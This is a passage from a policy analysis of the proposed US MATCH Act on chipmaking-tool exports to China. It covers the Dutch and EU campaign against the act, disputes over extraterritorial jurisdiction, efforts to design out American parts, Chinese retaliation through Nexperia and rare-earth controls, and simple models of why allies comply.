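Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes too far, especially because it covers technology that cannot be used to make AI chips (Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026)). This is doubtful for ASML's most important products in China, because immersion machines, including the old NXT:1980Di, can make AI chips through multiple patterning. The list of facilities better supports the minister's claim. The House and Senate versions would keep nearly all equipment out of every SMIC factory, including those that make only simple chips with machines too coarse for the critical layers of an AI processor.

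The Dutch government prefers to judge each sale separately, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology site IO+. This would let a maker of car chips buy an immersion machine that SMIC's advanced factories could not buy. It also requires officials to know how the buyer later uses the machine, and Dutch officials have no more freedom to inspect Chinese factories than American officials do.

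A servicing ban would remove one possible source of information about how chipmaking tools are used in China. ASML's engineers work inside Chinese factories and can see which machines are running, so a licence to service a machine could require the company to report changes in how it is used. This requirement would have limited effect because most of the engineers are Chinese nationals, and Beijing could forbid them to pass on what they see.

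CSIS adds that the bill is so broad that it would raise costs outside China too. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's machines, and if they produced less during the current memory shortage, companies everywhere would pay more for chips. Supporters of the bill could answer that some of this damage is intended, because CXMT is also developing high-bandwidth memory for AI.

### The Dutch campaign of 2026

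The Dutch government first tried to stop the bill through quiet diplomacy. In May Sjoerdsma told parliament he was worried about the bill's reach beyond American borders and its effect on ASML (Kroet, 2026, *US semiconductors bill risks harming ASML, Dutch trade minister says*). In June he took his objections to Lutnick and members of Congress in person (The Standard, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). Members of the Dutch royal family also lobbied against the bill, according to Reiners.

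In June the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI and tries to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. The Dutch government hoped that joining would show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Pax Silica's founding declaration sets out shared aims but does not bind members to particular licensing decisions, so a sceptical senator had little reason to accept membership in place of a ban.

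In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*, 2026). Until November, Reiners thought the bill was unlikely to pass. That month, a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened the supporters of tighter controls.

The campaign then became public. On 26 November Sjoerdsma called the issue a matter of national interest and told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed (Quell). Nearly every party present backed a motion asking Congress not to adopt the bill in its current form. In the motion, they accepted the American security concerns about chip technology and described Dutch export policy as very strict, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026).

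The Dutch parliament followed the motion with a letter to Congress, an unusual step for a national parliament. In it, parliament warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026)). On 4 December Jetten announced a letter from the cabinet as well. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). Sjoerdsma planned to cut short a visit to Qatar and spend two days in Washington the following week, before Congress voted.

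Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden also backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who had joined by video. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers.

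None of this has kept the bill out of the defence package. The reported change from a servicing ban to a servicing licence was already in the House substitute in April, so the summer and autumn campaign cannot explain it, although it looks like a concession to the allies.

### Asking Washington not to enforce the law

Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress adopted it. The Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (*Global Times*).

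President Trump might agree not to enforce the law against ASML. Reiners expects the White House to have considerable discretion and notes that Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. But that promise would give ASML little protection, because the American government generally has five years to bring a penalty case for an export violation. The next administration could fine the company for machines it shipped or serviced under this one, so ASML's lawyers would want a licence. If the final act allows BIS to license servicing, the Dutch could ask for generous licensing, which would be lawful and would protect the company for as long as the licences lasted.

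### What Europe could do in return

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU adopted it in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex, and the addition would take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected.

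ASML would then have to report to the Commission if the act affected its business, and it could not comply with American law by refusing to service a Chinese customer's scanner. European courts would not enforce American penalties against it, and it could sue in Europe for its losses. A company can also ask the Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law if not complying would seriously damage its interests.

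The EU blocking statute poorly protects a company that depends on American parts. BIS can punish ASML without going through a European court by stopping Cymer from shipping light sources out of San Diego. ASML would have to choose between a European fine and a shortage of parts, and would almost certainly ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American rules. If the Commission granted it, the statute would have achieved very little. The statute also failed to keep the French oil company Total and other large European businesses in Iran after 2018, although it forbade them to obey the American sanctions.

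The EU's highest court softened the statute somewhat in 2021, in a case between an Iranian bank and a German telephone company. It ruled that a company may end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. The court also told national judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company disproportionately. ASML could therefore decline new Chinese orders on commercial grounds fairly safely. Ending existing service contracts would be riskier, since a Chinese customer could sue in the Netherlands.

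The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, targets the foreign government instead. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The member governments decide, usually within eight weeks, whether it amounts to coercion. This takes a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.
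3. The Commission negotiates with the foreign government.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose tariffs, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, or restrict services, investment, intellectual property rights or exports.

The MATCH Act fits the definition unusually well, because it openly sets allies a deadline to change their rules and states what will happen if they miss it. But the regulation also requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. In its defence, Washington could cite China's military and eight years of talks.

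The Dutch do not yet have the votes. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it on 30 November have about 45 per cent of the EU's population, and they would need at least nine more governments. Some of the five may not vote with the Dutch, since supporting a protest is much easier than supporting tariffs on the United States. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said only that France was worried and would see what Congress decided.

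Timing is another problem, because the first two steps would take about six months, slightly longer than the bill's 150-day deadline. Like the blocking statute, the instrument could not supply ASML with light sources and could only make the policy more expensive for Washington. Restricting exports of lithography machines to American chip factories would hurt the United States most, but ASML would then lose its American sales as well as its Chinese ones.

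A government can also order a company to keep supplying a customer, as France did during the dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. In September 2025, the Netherlands used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. CSIS attributes the intervention partly to American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

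A Dutch order to maintain the machines would give ASML an excuse, because American courts have sometimes accepted that a company should not be punished for what a foreign government forced it to do on that government's own territory. But BIS could still refuse to license parts. It is also hard to imagine the Dutch government forcing its largest company to maintain machines that the government considers sensitive enough to control.

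Europe's best protection remains the dependence of American chipmakers on ASML, which makes a complete cut-off of parts unlikely.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

International law distinguishes between making a rule and enforcing it. American agents may not enforce American law in Veldhoven without Dutch permission. It is less clear whether Congress may regulate a sale from Veldhoven to Shanghai. Most governments accept that a state may regulate conduct abroad only if it has a recognised link to that conduct.

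Territory is the simplest link between the United States and the goods it regulates. The United States may decide what leaves its own soil and attach conditions, so it can tell Cymer not to supply light sources for scanners bound for China. The link is much weaker when a scanner assembled in the Netherlands contains a Taiwanese chip and the only American contribution is the design of a machine in the factory that made the chip.

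A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, which supports the American restrictions on US persons. But to apply this nationality principle to ASML, a Dutch company, Washington has to argue that American technology keeps its nationality wherever it goes and that anything made with it is American too. Few other governments accept this.

The protective principle is the best American argument. It allows a state to act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security or basic functions, for example by spying on it or forging its currency. During the pipeline dispute, a court in The Hague ordered an American-owned Dutch company to deliver equipment despite the American embargo, and held that this principle did not cover foreign policy interests. The United States has a stronger case with chip tools, because they can help China build weapons.

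A middle position is that the rules are permissible in principle but that the United States has justified them badly. On this view, Washington may restrict a foreign sale if it can show a close connection between the sale and a serious threat. It could probably show this for a scanner going to a factory that makes chips for the Chinese military, but would struggle to do so for an air-conditioning unit going to one of SMIC's older factories. The MATCH Act's sponsors also weaken the security argument when they speak of a level playing field, because the protective principle does not justify protecting American toolmakers' sales. This seems the most reasonable of the legal positions, and it would permit a narrow version of the FDPR but not the broadest parts of the act.

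No court is likely to settle the question. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The EU could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the United States would claim the national security exception. If it lost, it could appeal to a body that has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019.

### Consent to the rule elsewhere

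Supporters of the bill reply that the allies already tolerate the FDPR when it stops diversion through third countries. The EU also tries to control goods after they leave its territory. Since 2024 it has required exporters of certain goods to include a contract clause forbidding resale to Russia.

This is a good answer to the claim that extraterritorial rules are always unlawful, but a weaker one to the Dutch, whose position makes sense if it rests on consent. The United States helps enforce a control that the Netherlands also has when it stops a Dutch scanner from leaving Singapore for an advanced Chinese factory, but it overrules the Dutch minister when it stops a sale the minister has approved. Singapore, which BIS did not exempt, may be the ally most entitled to complain about the present rule.

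However, by accepting its exemption from the US export rules, the Netherlands also accepted the US claim of jurisdiction, which is now harder to call illegitimate.

### Why toolmakers do not sue in America

A toolmaker could ask an American court to strike down the FDPR, but companies rarely try, mainly because Congress has left them few grounds. Under the Export Control Reform Act, they cannot use the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary or badly reasoned. They can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but courts seldom accept such claims in matters of national security. In 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a request for an injunction from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that argued BIS had no authority to put it on the Entity List over human rights.

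American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. This gives a foreign toolmaker little help, because the Export Control Reform Act expressly covers re-exports by foreign persons. The company could still argue that a scanner with one Taiwanese chip is not "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a phrase the act does not define. The argument is serious, but the MATCH Act would weaken it by writing BIS's broad tests into law.

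Companies also have commercial reasons not to sue BIS. They still need its licences, and a lawsuit would reveal a lot about their suppliers and customers. Asking their own government to negotiate an exemption is usually less risky, as ASML's and Tokyo Electron's exemption in 2024 showed.

### What a negotiated regime could contain

The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot coordinate controls on chipmaking tools while Russia can block changes to its lists. The alternative is a smaller group of countries that make the tools and their critical parts: the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, probably with Germany and South Korea. They would agree on one list of tools and one definition of an advanced factory, and each would write both into its own law.

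Common lists would not be enough, because governments can apply the same list differently. During the Cold War, the Western allies dealt with this through CoCom, a committee in which any member could veto another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. A veto over Dutch licences would raise much the same objection as the MATCH Act. A milder EU rule could serve as a model. It requires a member state to consult any other member that has refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years before licensing the sale itself. If such a rule covered sales by Lam, ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan could still allow the sale of an etcher to SMIC after Washington had refused Lam a licence, but it would first have to explain its decision to Washington.

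The United States could offer allies incentives to join. BIS offered a modest one in September 2024, when it introduced controls on quantum computers, certain chip tools and other technologies but waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. An ally could therefore gain easier access to American goods by changing its own rules.

Compensation would be more expensive. According to IO+, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. Service fees from China are too small to account for all of that, so the estimate presumably includes lost machine sales. JP Morgan expects less damage and has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. ASML earned €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept earning at that rate and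 its net profit fell by the same proportion as Dassen's estimate for operating income, it would lose a little over €3 billion a year. The loss would be smaller if other chipmakers bought the machines that China could not. Washington could afford to cover it, but Congress would struggle to explain why Americans should pay a record-breaking Dutch company not to sell to China.

Incentives and threats can work together, which complicates the choice between agreement and compulsion. The earlier calculation weighed an ally's lost sales, M, and its lost control over licences, s, against the probability p that Washington would act alone. Now add an incentive worth c and the political cost at home, d, of giving in to a public threat. The ally should agree when

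M + d − c < p × (M + s)

If M is 10, s is 2 and there is no threat, the incentive has to be worth more than 10. If the ally sees a 50 per cent chance that Washington will act, the right-hand side is 6, and an incentive worth slightly more than 4 is enough. But if the threat also causes political damage of 3, the incentive has to exceed 7. In this example, the threat reduces the incentive needed unless the political damage exceeds 6.

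Sjoerdsma's statement that coercion makes voluntary cooperation very difficult implies that d is large. The nearly unanimous motion in the Dutch parliament suggests that d has grown in 2026. Nobody can measure it well enough to tell whether the threat now does more harm than good.

### Obstacles in The Hague, Tokyo and Washington

The Dutch and Japanese governments can add tools to their control lists by ministerial order, so only other parts of a deal would need the slow legislative work that CSIS expects. A binding treaty would normally need the approval of both parliaments, although an informal understanding like that of January 2023 would not. A general ban on repair work would also be difficult because EU law lets governments control technical assistance mainly when it may serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The Netherlands might need new legislation to stop an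 engineer from adjusting a scanner that makes commercial chips, and the MPs who would have to pass it have just voted against the American version.

Political conditions are poor in both countries. CSIS cites Trump's remarks about Japan, his threats against a NATO ally and American tariffs as reasons why neither public favours closer cooperation with Washington.

The United States has also made itself less able to negotiate. BIS has limited its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and their contact with foreign governments, and many of the specialists who negotiated earlier deals have left, according to CSIS. The United States would need these specialists even if it compelled allies to comply, because BIS would still have to list the chokepoint tools and judge the allies' rules.

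## The case that compulsion weakens itself

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) works because toolmakers worldwide use American technology, and controls on chip tools work because Chinese factories need foreign machines. Critics of compulsion argue that every use of the rule gives toolmakers a reason to drop American technology and China a reason to end its dependence on foreign machines. If they are right, the MATCH Act could hold China back for some years and still leave Washington with less influence over chipmaking than it has now.

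Many of these critics have sales at stake. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned in November that the proposed curbs would probably speed up China's work on rival technology. SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, warned in August 2020 that the tighter Huawei rules would discourage foreign chipmakers from buying American equipment and software.

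The Chinese government has the most obvious interest in making this case. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) describes American policy as a "self-defeating trap" that alienates allies. But if Beijing thought the controls mainly helped its own toolmakers, it would have little reason to fight them so hard. It may expect the controls to hurt China for a decade and help it afterwards. CSIS, which doesn't sell chipmaking tools, also argues that the United States loses leverage as it reduces its exports.

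### Taking the American parts out

Design-out means replacing American parts, software or technology so that US rules no longer apply. Neil Suri, an analyst at the consultancy Capstone, writes in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (2026) that if the bill passes, ASML could either give up as much as $8 billion in Chinese revenue or design out American inputs by rebuilding its supply chain, which would be "extremely challenging".

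A toolmaker's gain from designing out US parts depends on where BIS sets the threshold. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, a company just above the limit can avoid US controls by replacing a few of those parts. The December 2024 rule removes that option for listed tools, because a single chip can bring a whole scanner under US rules. To avoid them, ASML would need chips from a factory that runs without American tools, and the companies trying hardest to run such factories are in China.

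Replacing American components could weaken enforcement. If ASML bought its light sources from Japan's Gigaphoton instead of making them in San Diego, the US Bureau of Industry and Security could still accuse it of a violation but would have fewer American components to withhold.

There is no well-documented case of a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker removing American content from a product to escape the chip-tool rules. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that it won't happen, because toolmakers don't publish their parts lists and exports from both countries have been exempt since the rules began. The MATCH Act could end that exemption.

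The best-known redesign is Huawei's. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Huawei had to, because American suppliers could no longer sell to it. An allied toolmaker can still buy American parts, and would replace them only if it expected the rules to cost it more than the redesign.

### Satellites without American parts

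An older case shows that allied companies will do this when enough business depends on it. In 1999 the United States put commercial communications satellites under its arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). After that, one listed American part put a whole foreign satellite under US control, and the US government would not license launches on Chinese rockets.

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite without the listed parts and marketed it as "ITAR-free". China launched several of these satellites between 2005 and 2012. American suppliers complained for years about lost business, and in 2013 Congress allowed the president to relax the satellite rules, though not the ban on Chinese launches.

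Thales Alenia's satellites contained some American technology, although their name implied they had none. American investigators found that Aeroflex, a US electronics supplier, had misclassified some parts that ended up in satellites launched from China. Aeroflex paid an $8 million penalty in 2013, and Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

The French engineers also had an easier task than ASML's would have, because they had to avoid only parts on the American arms list and could use ordinary American chips.

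### A cleaning tool and a scanner

A wafer-cleaning machine consists largely of tanks or spray nozzles, pumps, valves, a robot arm, sensors and a control computer. Japanese companies such as Screen lead this market, and Japanese and European suppliers make good versions of most of the parts. Replacing an American valve would mean retesting the machine with each customer, which might take months. The control computer would still contain chips, so the redesigned machine would probably remain subject to the EAR under the December 2024 rule.

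A lithography machine depends on American work that is much harder to replace. ASML makes important modules in Wilton, Connecticut, and light sources in San Diego. Gigaphoton sells an alternative light source for immersion DUV machines, but nobody else sells one for ASML's EUV machines. The EUV source fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego light-source maker, in 2013 largely to get it working. Moving production to Veldhoven would not solve the legal problem, because the designs would still be American technology.

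ASML cannot sell EUV machines to China, but their dependence on American parts still limits what it can do with the machines it does sell there. If ASML removed American parts from its immersion scanners and then defied BIS, Washington could withhold parts for the EUV scanners it sells to everyone else. ASML would be risking its most important product to protect a fifth of its sales. A Japanese maker of cleaning tools with few American suppliers has less to fear, so efforts to design out American parts are more likely to begin with a company like that.

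Over time, ASML could choose fewer American suppliers for new generations of its machines. It would have more reason to do so if it suspected that Washington was using the rules to help American companies. According to Ma, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, has complained that it "doesn't add up" for the United States to still let some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more from its allies.

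### The sales that pay for research

Toolmakers spend between a tenth and a seventh of their sales on research, so critics fear that losing Chinese customers will slow down the next generation of machines. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that when Washington restricted exports to particular Chinese companies, their American suppliers lost about 2.5 per cent of their stock-market value on average, or $130 billion altogether. The economists found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost customers.

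However, annual accounts show research spending rising at all five of the largest toolmakers. The table compares their fiscal years ending in 2022 and 2025.

| Company | Sales, 2022 | Sales, 2025 | Research, 2022 | Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €21.2 billion | €32.7 billion | €3.3 billion | €4.7 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | ¥2.0 trillion | ¥2.4 trillion | ¥158 billion | ¥250 billion |
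| Applied Materials | $25.8 billion | $28.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Lam Research | $17.2 billion | $18.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| KLA | $9.2 billion | $12.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

Results from Lam and Tokyo Electron suggest that toolmakers do not quickly cut research spending when sales fall. In their 2024 accounting years, Lam's sales fell by 14 per cent and Tokyo Electron's by 17 per cent, mostly because memory makers had cut their orders. Lam raised its research spending by 10 per cent that year, and Tokyo Electron by 6 per cent.

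The figures also support the critics to some extent. Research spending grew by roughly a quarter to a third at the American companies, more slowly than at ASML and Tokyo Electron. One would expect this gap if American controls had moved business to allied competitors, though it could also reflect differences in the machines the companies sell and the currencies they report in.

Sales rose partly because AI companies wanted more chips and Chinese factories bought tools early for fear of future bans, so none of this isolates the effect of the controls. In October 2022 Applied expected the new rules to cost it up to $2.5 billion in its next fiscal year. It still had record sales that year, but it might have sold even more without the rules.

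ASML's research currently looks fairly safe from a loss of Chinese sales. The company spent €1.3 billion on research in the second quarter of 2026, according to ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026), or a little over €5 billion a year at that rate. If it lost its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, it would spend about €1 billion less a year. But its third-quarter net profit of €5 billion would nearly pay for a year of research. It also expects total sales to grow by about €12 billion in 2026, which is more than its entire Chinese business, so it could have sold nothing in China this year and still have sold more than in 2025.

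If export rules block some of ASML's sales, it could probably sell some of those machines elsewhere. 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports that ASML's plan to make about 30 per cent more immersion and standard EUV machines in 2027 will not satisfy demand, and that customers expect shortages until at least 2028. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML is considering a further 30 per cent increase in 2028.

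ASML has already planned for a smaller Chinese market. In October 2025 it told investors that it expected a significant fall in Chinese sales in 2026 but no fall in its total sales (ASML, 2025). The Chinese decline did not come, but management evidently did not think one would endanger the company.

A slump in AI investment would strengthen the critics' argument, because ASML would have fewer other buyers and Chinese orders would matter most when money for research was short. The argument also depends on the kind of restriction. ASML's revenue from servicing in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, against up to $9 billion for all its Chinese sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A servicing ban would barely affect the research budget unless it also reduced ASML's machine sales.

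### Nexperia and the affiliates rule

China has retaliated against American controls since soon after the current tool rules began. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS applied the FDPR to chip tools, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and threatened to hold companies in other countries liable for passing them on. A dispute in the autumn of 2025 did more damage, much of it to companies outside both countries.

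The BIS Affiliates Rule, which covers companies owned by listed organisations, took effect on 29 September 2025. One such company was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into cars by the hundred. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Dutch court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

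The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions on 30 September, and a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive the following week. The government said it acted because of serious management failings and the risk that knowledge would leave Europe, not at Washington's request. Suri treats the intervention as a sign of Dutch independence. The court documents better support CSIS's view that American pressure played a part, although the Dutch government had worries of its own.

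On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Nexperia's European plants kept making wafers but could not get enough of them packaged. Within weeks Honda had stopped work at a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and German carmakers were looking for replacement chips. China began exempting civilian orders in early November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia on 19 November.

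This case concerned ownership and involved no advanced chips, but it is relevant to chip tools because an ally acted at least partly under the influence of an American rule with extraterritorial effects. China got the Dutch to back down in only seven weeks by withholding parts worth a few cents each.

### China's own foreign direct product rule

On 9 October, while carmakers were looking for chips, China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and other equipment. For the first time, the rules also covered certain goods that foreign companies made abroad. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

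Like the American de minimis rule, they required a Chinese licence for a listed foreign-made item if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Like the FDPR, they also required one if the manufacturer had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. A German company would have needed Beijing's permission to sell ASML in the Netherlands a listed magnet worth €1,000 that contained €1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. China intended to refuse licences for foreign military buyers and to decide case by case on goods for making chips of 14 nanometres or less, or for making the tools that produce such chips.

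Washington's example probably influenced the design of these rules, but it was only one cause. China's 2020 export control law already provided for some extraterritorial enforcement, and the two countries were in a tariff war. The clearest link is to the Affiliates Rule. China announced the rare-earth controls ten days after that rule took effect, and its commerce ministry named the rule among the American measures that had provoked them.

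Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent the next day. He and Xi met on 30 October and agreed to a truce, under which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. The part of the Chinese rules covering foreign-made goods was due to start in December, so it never took effect. The suspension of the American rule benefited Applied Materials, which had expected the rule to cost it about $600 million in sales in its 2026 fiscal year.

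BIS introduced a rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, then withdrew it within six weeks because China could threaten the supply of magnets. This is the best evidence that retaliation can weaken American export controls.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of export controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiated a longer trade deal with the United States (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The suspension covers six notices on superhard materials, rare earths and batteries (Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026)). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same day (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). Until then, companies owned by listed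 organisations can still fall outside the Entity List restrictions.

China has also paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January (王 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). Its April 2025 licensing system for seven other rare earths remains in force and covers dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the strongest magnets. If the MATCH Act becomes law in December, Beijing can respond within weeks by letting its suspensions expire.

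### Threats to Tokyo and The Hague

China has threatened Japan over chip tools, but so far little punishment can be clearly traced to Japan's controls. In 2024 Toyota privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals if Japan tightened its controls, according to Bloomberg. Japan tightened them in 2025 anyway, and China protested. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and opened an anti-dumping investigation into a Japanese chipmaking chemical. Those measures followed remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about defending Taiwan, so they are weak evidence of how China punishes tool controls.

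China has used both threats and diplomacy with the Netherlands. In April its commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act passed. In November the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint declaration in Beijing reaffirming their dialogue on export controls, one day before Sjoerdsma attacked the bill in parliament (Ma). CSIS notes that Dutch manufacturers depend on critical imports from China.

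New Chinese laws also put the companies at legal risk. On 7 April 2026 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued regulations that allow countermeasures against unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. According to IO+, decrees adopted this year expose foreign companies to heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing a Chinese scanner because BIS had refused a licence, it could face a fine or a lawsuit in China.

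These laws seem to give ASML a reason to prefer a Dutch ban to an American one, since a Dutch company that obeys its own government is not submitting to another country's jurisdiction. They would also deter ASML less once Washington had forced it out of China completely, because it would no longer have a growing Chinese business to lose. It would mainly have to worry about its local staff, unpaid bills and supplies of Chinese materials.

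### Would China have replaced foreign tools anyway?

Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that China decided to replace foreign chip tools long before the United States restricted them. The Chinese lithography company SMEE was founded in 2002. The government started a national programme for chipmaking equipment in the 2000s, created a large chip investment fund in 2014 and launched the Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build up domestic toolmakers and eventually drive ASML from the market (IO+). If he is right, US restraint would not protect ASML's Chinese sales in the long run.

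The history shows convincingly what the Chinese government wanted, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese chipmakers would have bought. A new etcher that ruins a few more wafers can cost a factory far more than it saves, so chipmakers had good commercial reasons to keep buying proven foreign tools. Controls weaken those reasons. A factory that may lose its Lam etchers has to try a Chinese supplier's machine, which the supplier can then improve on a real production line.

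ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would restrict eleven-year-old technology and could lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally faster, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). The age is about right for the NXT:1980Di, though the bill also covers ASML's newest immersion machines. But China already has more than 300 DUV machines that its engineers could take apart. A servicing ban would give them more reason to do so, and would also deprive them of help from ASML's specialists.

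Comparing restricted and unrestricted tools could help separate the effect of the controls from that of the older plans. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market rose from 10 to 40 per cent for tools under foreign controls, and from 10 to 25 per cent for similar tools that anyone could still sell. The older plans and ordinary progress would explain about 15 percentage points of the first increase, and the controls the other 15. Researchers could also compare factories in this way, since those that make simple chips have kept better access to foreign tools than those that make advanced chips.

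The comparison has two weaknesses. Chipmakers may buy Chinese versions of unrestricted tools because they fear restrictions later, so the method could underestimate the effect of the controls. CSIS also reports that since December 2025 China has required its chip factories to get at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. This requirement increases both shares, so data from before that date would be more useful. Records of when chipmakers first tested Chinese tools would be better still, because they would show whether testing began before October 2022.

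Technical difficulty also limits how much either explanation can account for. Foreign governments have restricted lithography more than any other category of tool, which gives China a strong incentive to build good scanners of its own, but Chinese production still meets only about 1 per cent of the country's needs (CSIS).

A ban could still be worthwhile even if it speeds up China's progress. Suppose Chinese companies would match ASML's immersion machines in twelve years without a ban and in eight years with one. The ban would end the chokepoint four years early, but Washington would have used it for eight years instead of saving it for later. That makes sense if the next eight years matter most for AI, as the act's sponsors believe, but not if the existing controls already cause most of the delay and the ban would add little to it.

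## Whether pressure produces allied controls that last

The Netherlands and Japan have tightened their controls on chip tools several times since 2019, usually after American officials asked them to. Supporters of the MATCH Act conclude that pressure works and that Washington should apply more. Opponents think the two governments acted because they saw a danger themselves. A third possibility is that they cooperated in exchange for exemptions from US rules.

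An allied government's motive for adopting controls affects how long they will last. A government that adopted them out of fear may relax them once the fear passes, and one that adopted them to get an exemption may drop them if it loses the exemption. A government that shares the US concern has a reason to keep them whatever Washington does.

### An ally's choice as a sum

The earlier calculations assumed that Washington would at worst impose its own controls on an ally's exports. It can also punish a company that ignores those controls by cutting it off from American parts and technology. An ally that considers only the costs should comply when

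p × L > M + d

As before, p is the chance that Washington carries out its threat and M is the sales lost in China. L is the loss from being cut off, and d now covers Chinese retaliation as well as the political damage from giving in.

Complying would cost ASML about €9 billion a year (M). The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a cut-off would cost ASML €40 billion of its roughly €45 billion in annual sales, and the Dutch government would pay €3 billion to avoid the political damage of complying. The total cost of complying is then €12 billion, so the government should comply if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of a cut-off. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, the expected loss from refusing is €4 billion, so it should refuse.

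Shared concern and payment reduce the right-hand side. If the ally itself values keeping the tools out of China at b, and Washington offers an incentive worth c, the condition becomes

p × L > M + d − b − c

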